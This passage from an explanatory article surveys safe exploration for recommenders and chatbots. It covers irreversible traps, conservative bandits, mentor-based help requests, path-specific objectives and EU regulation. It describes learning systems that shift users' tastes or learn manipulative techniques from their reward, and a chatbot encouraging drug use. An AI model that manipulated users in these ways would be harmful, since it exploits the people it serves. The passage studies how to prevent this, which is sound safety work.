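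A system may also be unable to tell whether recovery is rare or impossible. If each attempt to win back a customer works with probability ε, success takes 1/ε attempts on average, and a long run of failures is consistent with both a tiny ε and an ε of zero. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that, without prior knowledge, an algorithm that learns efficiently when a better state is reachable has to keep looking for it when it is not, so its regret can't stay logarithmic. More recent theory, such as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), still assumes that the learner can reach every state from every other.

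### A learner that has to try everything

One response is to set a weaker standard, which allows the learner to fall into a trap as long as it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it ends up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this standard is dangerous if the learner has to meet it in every environment that a computer could simulate.

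Their theorem concerns any event at all, such as the learner's own destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means roughly that the learner never again gets a recognisable chance to cause it. They call a learner that can no longer reach its own destruction "incapacitated", because an advanced system would have to lose many ordinary abilities first. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings almost the maximum reward forever. The proof runs as follows:

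1. Suppose the learner keeps getting chances to try some course of action but stops after 50 attempts.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen, except that the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The learner has to do well in that world too, so it can't stop at 50. The same argument applies to any other number, so it makes infinitely many attempts.
4. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance that the event has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

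With ε at 1 in 1,000, the chance of having avoided the event is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000.

Engineers limit the actions of a deployed recommender or chatbot, and the system can stop testing options that look poor, because it doesn't have to succeed in every world that a computer could simulate. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it is sensible for a learner to stop testing. A safe action always earns 0.5. The alternative earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, but that date may never come. After a failed test at step 100, the learner assigns a probability of about 99% to the alternative never earning 1. With γ = 0.9, another test is then worth at most 0.46 on the same scale, which is less than 0.5, so the learner keeps to the safe action. It may miss something better, but a system that has to avoid disasters must accept that risk.

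### Which effects are hard to undo

Engineers can undo a policy change in minutes, but its effects on people fade more slowly. In Google's ad studies, people's readiness to click on ads took months to settle, so recovery from a bad policy would probably take months too. X users who left the ranked feed kept following accounts they had found there. A creator who gives up because nobody sees their videos may never return. Some harms cannot be undone, such as an injury after bad advice, or the theft of customers' data through a security flaw in AI-written code.

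Whether a change counts as reversible also depends on how the operator describes the situation. A service that loses a subscriber can restore its subscriber count by recruiting another, but that doesn't restore the savings of the person who lost them on a bad café idea. If the operator's model contains only totals, D may look small even though some of the people counted in them can't get back to where they were.

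### Keeping the reward above a baseline

Conservative bandits limit how much a service can lose while it explores. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. If the usual action earns μ₀ on average, the total expected reward after every step t has to satisfy

total reward ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

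with α = 0.1 in this case. The algorithm treats any surplus over this minimum as a budget for exploration. At each step, it finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, then works out a pessimistic estimate of the budget that would remain after choosing it. If that estimate is not negative, it tries the option. Otherwise it takes the usual action, which adds α × μ₀ to the budget.

Suppose the usual action earns 0.5. Each use of it adds 0.05 to the budget, while a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45. So at first the algorithm has to take the usual action nine times for each trial of an unknown option. As evidence accumulates that an option is good, trials of it use up less of the budget or add to it.

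The extra regret from this caution is roughly proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Cutting the tolerated loss from 10% to 1% therefore makes the extra regret about ten times as large. A simpler approach, which builds up a large reserve before exploring, multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example. In simulations with five options, the conservative algorithm eventually did almost as well as one without the constraint.

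The guarantee applies to the operator's total reward, not to each user's experience, so a service could meet a 10% limit even if it gave one user in ten nothing of value. It also protects only what the reward measures. In the cooking and gossip example, cooking earns 0.5 per visit and a 10% limit requires an average of 0.45, so each cooking visit adds 0.05 to the exploration budget. If the system knows that gossip earns 0.4 at first, ten cooking visits build up enough budget for the ten gossip visits that change the user's taste. Gossip then earns 0.7, so each further visit adds 0.25 to the budget, five times as much as a cooking visit. The safeguard would therefore allow more exploration after the user's taste changed.

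*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the user, such as recommendations. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a further problem. When actions change later situations, returning to the usual policy may not start rebuilding the budget at once. For example, after a month of clickbait, readers may trust a news site less, so its old policy earns less than it used to.

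### Recommending items that the logs do not cover

A conservative bandit must judge how risky an option is, which is hard for items the old policy never showed. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, first tried to train a safe policy from the old policy's logs alone. They allowed only policies whose expected reward would, with high probability, exceed a threshold such as 95% of the old policy's. To check this, they reweighted the logged results to estimate the new policy's reward and subtracted a margin for statistical error.

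This check values new items at zero because they have no logged results to reweight. If a policy gives new items 5% of its recommendations, that 5% adds nothing to the policy's estimated value, however good the items are. In a simulation built from film ratings, with 800 old films and 200 new ones, the method never fell below the limit but hardly ever recommended a new film. Other methods estimated the new films' value with a model and recommended more of them, but often fell below the limit.

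The researchers therefore added a small number of successive releases, in a method called DEPSUE. If an early release scores above the limit, later ones can use the surplus to try more new items. For example, suppose the old policy scores 100 and the limit is 95. If the first release scores 105, the second may score as low as 85, because the average of the two would still be 95.

The test used a dataset of Wikipedia articles and labels, with 8,000 labels treated as familiar items and 2,000 as new ones. The table compares DEPSUE, with five releases, to a much simpler rule that follows the old policy 95% of the time and picks new items at random the other 5%.

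| Old policy | Method | Reward compared with old policy | Share of new items | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | Simple 5% rule | 99% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | DEPSUE | 103% | 10.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | Simple 5% rule | 98% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | DEPSUE | 101% | 6.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | Simple 5% rule | 98% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE | 97% | 2.4% | 2 of 30 |

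DEPSUE did best when the old policy left much room for improvement. When the old policy was nearly optimal, the simple rule explored twice as much, earned slightly more and never broke the limit. A service with a good recommender might therefore do just as well by reserving a small share of its traffic for new items.

No live users took part, and the simulations assumed that a recommendation does not change what people like later. The limit also applies to the average over all releases so far. In the example with scores of 105 and 85, the people who receive the second release get worse results from exploration, which the limit allows because the score from earlier users was high.

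### Asking a supervisor first

All of these methods learn that an action is bad by trying it on someone. Plaut and colleagues propose asking a human supervisor, whom they call a mentor, before acting in an unfamiliar situation. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), aimed only to avoid irreparable harm. The newer method also has to earn a high reward. It follows these steps:

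1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The system looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is similar enough, the system goes ahead, although it still asks the mentor occasionally so that it can keep learning.
4. If it is not, the system asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and remembers the answer.

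The guarantee compares the system with the mentor when both start from the same place, so falling into a trap the mentor would have avoided counts as a failure. Plaut and colleagues prove that the system's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall towards zero over time. They assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is about equally safe in a very similar one. For instance, a medical system could treat a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray much like a 3-millimetre one.

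The number of requests for help can be enormous. If n numbers describe each situation, it grows in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 requests if one number were enough to describe a situation, and 530,000 if it took ten. The neural linear bandit described earlier used 128 numbers for each pairing of a user and a video, which would mean asking on about 95% of steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of requests.

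The proof also assumes that the system can perfectly measure how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. Slow influence is especially easy to miss. Each of ten gossip videos may look like an ordinary recommendation, so the system would ask for help only if its description of the situation included the whole series of videos and how the user was changing.

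Cohen and colleagues describe another system, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. Both approaches depend on a mentor who avoids serious harm. Cohen and colleagues add that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed it. A supervisor who demonstrates what to do may therefore be safer than one who only approves or rejects the system's proposals.

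### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach is to leave the system free to explore but stop rewarding it for changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by choosing a "delicate" part of the environment, such as users' tastes. It is delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Training then scores each possible action in three steps:

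1. Choose a default way of acting, such as recommending at random.
2. Predict how the user's tastes would develop under that default.
3. Calculate the reward that the action would earn if tastes developed in that way, whatever the action would really do to them.

In a toy example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and collects the 10. Under the path-specific objective, training scores each action as if the person had stayed on the path, so pushing brings no benefit and the robot takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the robot uses the short path. A recommender trained this way could respond to a user's new interest in gossip without being rewarded for creating it.

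A path-specific objective removes the recommender's incentive to change users' tastes but, unlike the penalty on preference shifts described earlier, does not penalize such changes, so the recommender can still cause them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

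In their main experiment, they took Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site and changed the outer loop's score so that it ignored any gain from changes in readers' interests. This slowed the drift in those interests without much effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued because it was built into the simulation's rules, and even random recommendations changed readers somewhat. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but increased it later.

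The method also needs a causal model of the users. To measure the required reward directly, an experimenter would need a person who had watched ten gossip videos but whose tastes had developed as if they had not, and no A/B test can produce such a person. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these quantities, except for effects within a single step, so engineers have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions. If the causal model wrongly predicts that most people would drift towards gossip anyway, the objective will again reward a recommender for pushing it.

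When engineers can't separate the causal routes, they can penalise side effects in general:

score = usefulness − λ × side effects

The weight λ is hard to choose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a fixed weight on a simulated agent moving around a grid, where it can do more harm in some seasons than in others. In summer, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than one that adjusted its caution to keep violations near a target rate. In winter, when there was less to harm, the fixed-weight agent kept stopping unnecessarily. An adjustable weight could suit a live service, where conditions also change, but the operator would still have to measure the side effects.

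### Small releases and long comparisons

Staged releases limit how many people are exposed to a new policy at each stage, and they don't require a model of the user. An operator might give the policy to 0.1% of users, then 1%, then 10%, and stop if something goes wrong. But a small stage can miss rare harms. If 10,000 people use a new assistant and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the 95% confidence limit), which would be 30,000 people among 100 million users.

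Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear, so adding more short stages doesn't help. Some effects, such as congestion, also depend on scale. To measure them, the operator has to assign a whole city or a separate share of the catalogue to each arm, and keep each policy in place for much longer than a daily switchback test does.

To detect slow changes, a service can keep a random group of users on an older policy for a year or more. Suppose 5% of users normally leave each year. With 10,000 people in the comparison group and many more on the new policy, the operator could probably detect a difference of half a percentage point, which would be a little over twice the standard error. Rarer problems need larger groups. At the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a group of 10,000 would include about 15 cases, and a rise to 20 could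 easily be due to chance.

Keeping a comparison group also has drawbacks. If the new policy is better, people in the group go without it. A recommender that engineers have frozen for a year also has no data on new videos, so the group could do worse simply because its recommendations are out of date. The experiment suggested earlier, with two policies that differ only in whether they get credit for later visits, avoids the second problem if engineers keep updating both.

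The comparison is useful only if it includes outcomes outside the reward. A navigation company could count cars on residential streets, a video platform could contact creators who have stopped posting, and a chat service could ask people months later whether its advice worked out. Such surveys need to reach people who have left, since those who stay are likely to be more satisfied. Operators should be careful about using these measures to choose among many candidate policies, because the measures then become part of what the outer loop rewards, and policies that happen to influence the measures themselves will have an advantage.

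### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks that arise from their services, including their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year and before they deploy any functionality that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, harm to minors, and negative effects on elections and public debate.

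The rest of the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the assessment to consider the design of recommender systems. Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that these duties concern how a service works, not individual posts.

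The Act does not limit how much a platform can explore, and it does not generally require platforms to ask users before including them in A/B tests. A company must assess the risks before a test only if it is deploying a new functionality likely to have a critical impact. A new reward based on months of return visits seems more likely to qualify than a new way to choose thumbnails. This rule is poorly suited to policies that learn continuously. If a system retrains every few hours, its behaviour could change a great deal without any single update looking like a new functionality, and the next yearly assessment might be months away.

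Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. People who choose that version probably already differ from other users, so they cannot replace a random comparison group.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and bans some kinds of influence, whatever the size of the company. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that cause such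 harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Calling a release an experiment therefore does not put it outside the ban. The ban covers systems with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it might apply to a policy that learned a deceptive technique from its reward without anyone planning it. It is less clear when a technique that nobody chose would count as "purposefully manipulative".

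A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in users with a disability could fall under either ban. A recommender that gradually moved people from cooking videos to celebrity gossip would probably fall under neither, because it would be hard to show deception or significant harm.
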